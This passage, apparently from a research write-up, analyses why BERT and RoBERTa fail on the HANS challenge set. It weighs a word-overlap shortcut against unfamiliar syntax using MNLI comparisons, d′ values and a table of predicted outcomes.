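| | High-overlap MNLI | 97.1 | 93.6 | 3.42 | −0.19 |

RoBERTa large scored 56.2% on HANS's non-entailment pairs and 93.6% on MNLI's. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the size of a failure on a test like HANS is hard to interpret because new sentence structures could cause part of it.

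But the two sets also differ in word overlap. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, while in most of the MNLI pairs the hypothesis probably contains at least one word that is missing from the premise. A model that follows the rule "if all the words overlap, answer entailment" can get those pairs right just by noticing the new word. Rajaee and colleagues found nearly the same gap for BERT between non-entailment pairs with complete overlap and those with slightly less. MNLI can't easily provide a fairer comparison because, at the rates in its training set, its development set of 9,815 pairs would contain only about 7 to 18 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap, depending on how one matches words.

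The d′ values also suggest that RoBERTa large relies on the shortcut. If unfamiliar grammar were the main problem, the model should be worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart on HANS than on MNLI. Its d′ is almost as high on HANS, and most of the gap in accuracy comes from a much stronger lean toward "entailment". For BERT base, d′ is less than half as high on HANS as on MNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may explain more of its failure. Both HANS figures pool subcases on which the models behave very differently, and RoBERTa large's is also imprecise because 99.9% is so close to the ceiling.

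### What each reading predicts

The three readings lead to different curves on tests that researchers could run on the same series of models.

| Why weak models fail on HANS | Accuracy on syntax without a shortcut | Effect of a few more counterexamples | Order in which HANS subcases rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know the syntax | Rises late, along with HANS | Small | Hardest grammar last |
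| They know it but rely on overlap | Rises early, well before HANS | Large, and spreads to other subcases | Close together, for grammar the model knows |
| They haven't met the constructions in NLI training | High for familiar constructions | Large only for the same construction | Rarest constructions in MNLI last |

Unfamiliar grammar can explain accuracy near 0% only if the model is also using the shortcut, since a model that guessed would score well above that. Unfamiliar grammar could still determine how long accuracy stays near 0%, because a model that doesn't know the grammar has nothing better than the shortcut to use.

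Some of the earlier results fit this division. Subject-object swaps use plain active sentences, so unfamiliar grammar probably doesn't explain why some runs scored 0% on them, and other runs from the same starting weights did much better. None of the 100 runs scored above 4% on passives. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on HANS-style pairs, it improved on unseen sentences with prepositional phrases but not on unseen passives.

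In Tu and colleagues' study, removing high-overlap counterexamples from the training data sent most pretrained models back to about 50% on HANS. This result fits both the second and third readings, because those pairs teach a model that overlap isn't enough for entailment and also show it sentence structures in which the same words mean something different. Distinguishing the two readings would require counterexamples written in constructions that HANS doesn't use. If adding them raised accuracy on HANS as much as adding the same number of HANS-like pairs, the models would have needed only a reason to use syntax they already knew.
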